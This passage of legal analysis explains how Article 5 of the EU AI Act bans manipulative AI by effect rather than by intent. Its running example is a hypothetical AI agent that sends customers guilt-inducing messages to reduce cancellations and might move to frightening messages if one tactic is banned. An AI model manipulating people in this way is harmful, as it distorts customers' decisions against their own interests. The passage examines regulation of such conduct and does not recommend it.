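Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective" or the "effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty with the same objective or effect.

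The European Commission's narrower first draft, in 2021, banned subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, which would have required regulators to prove an aim. The final version lets them prove an effect instead. The company whose agent used guilt-inducing messages to reduce cancellations may never have wanted to manipulate anyone, and nobody may be able to establish what the agent was aiming at. If the messages seriously distort customers' decisions and cause significant harm, the effect could be enough.

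Article 5 still refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but it does not specify whose purpose counts. If regulators had to prove that the company chose the technique in order to manipulate, they would face much the same difficulty as American prosecutors. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, reduce this difficulty by stating that a company need not have intended the significant harm. They also make an exception for distortions caused by outside factors the company could not reasonably foresee or control.

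Punishing people for effects they did not intend would be harsh in criminal law. It is easier to defend in Article 5, which regulators enforce with fines on companies and orders to withdraw products. But a regulator that proved only the effect would not know whether a ban on guilt-inducing messages would stop the agent or lead it to try frightening messages instead.
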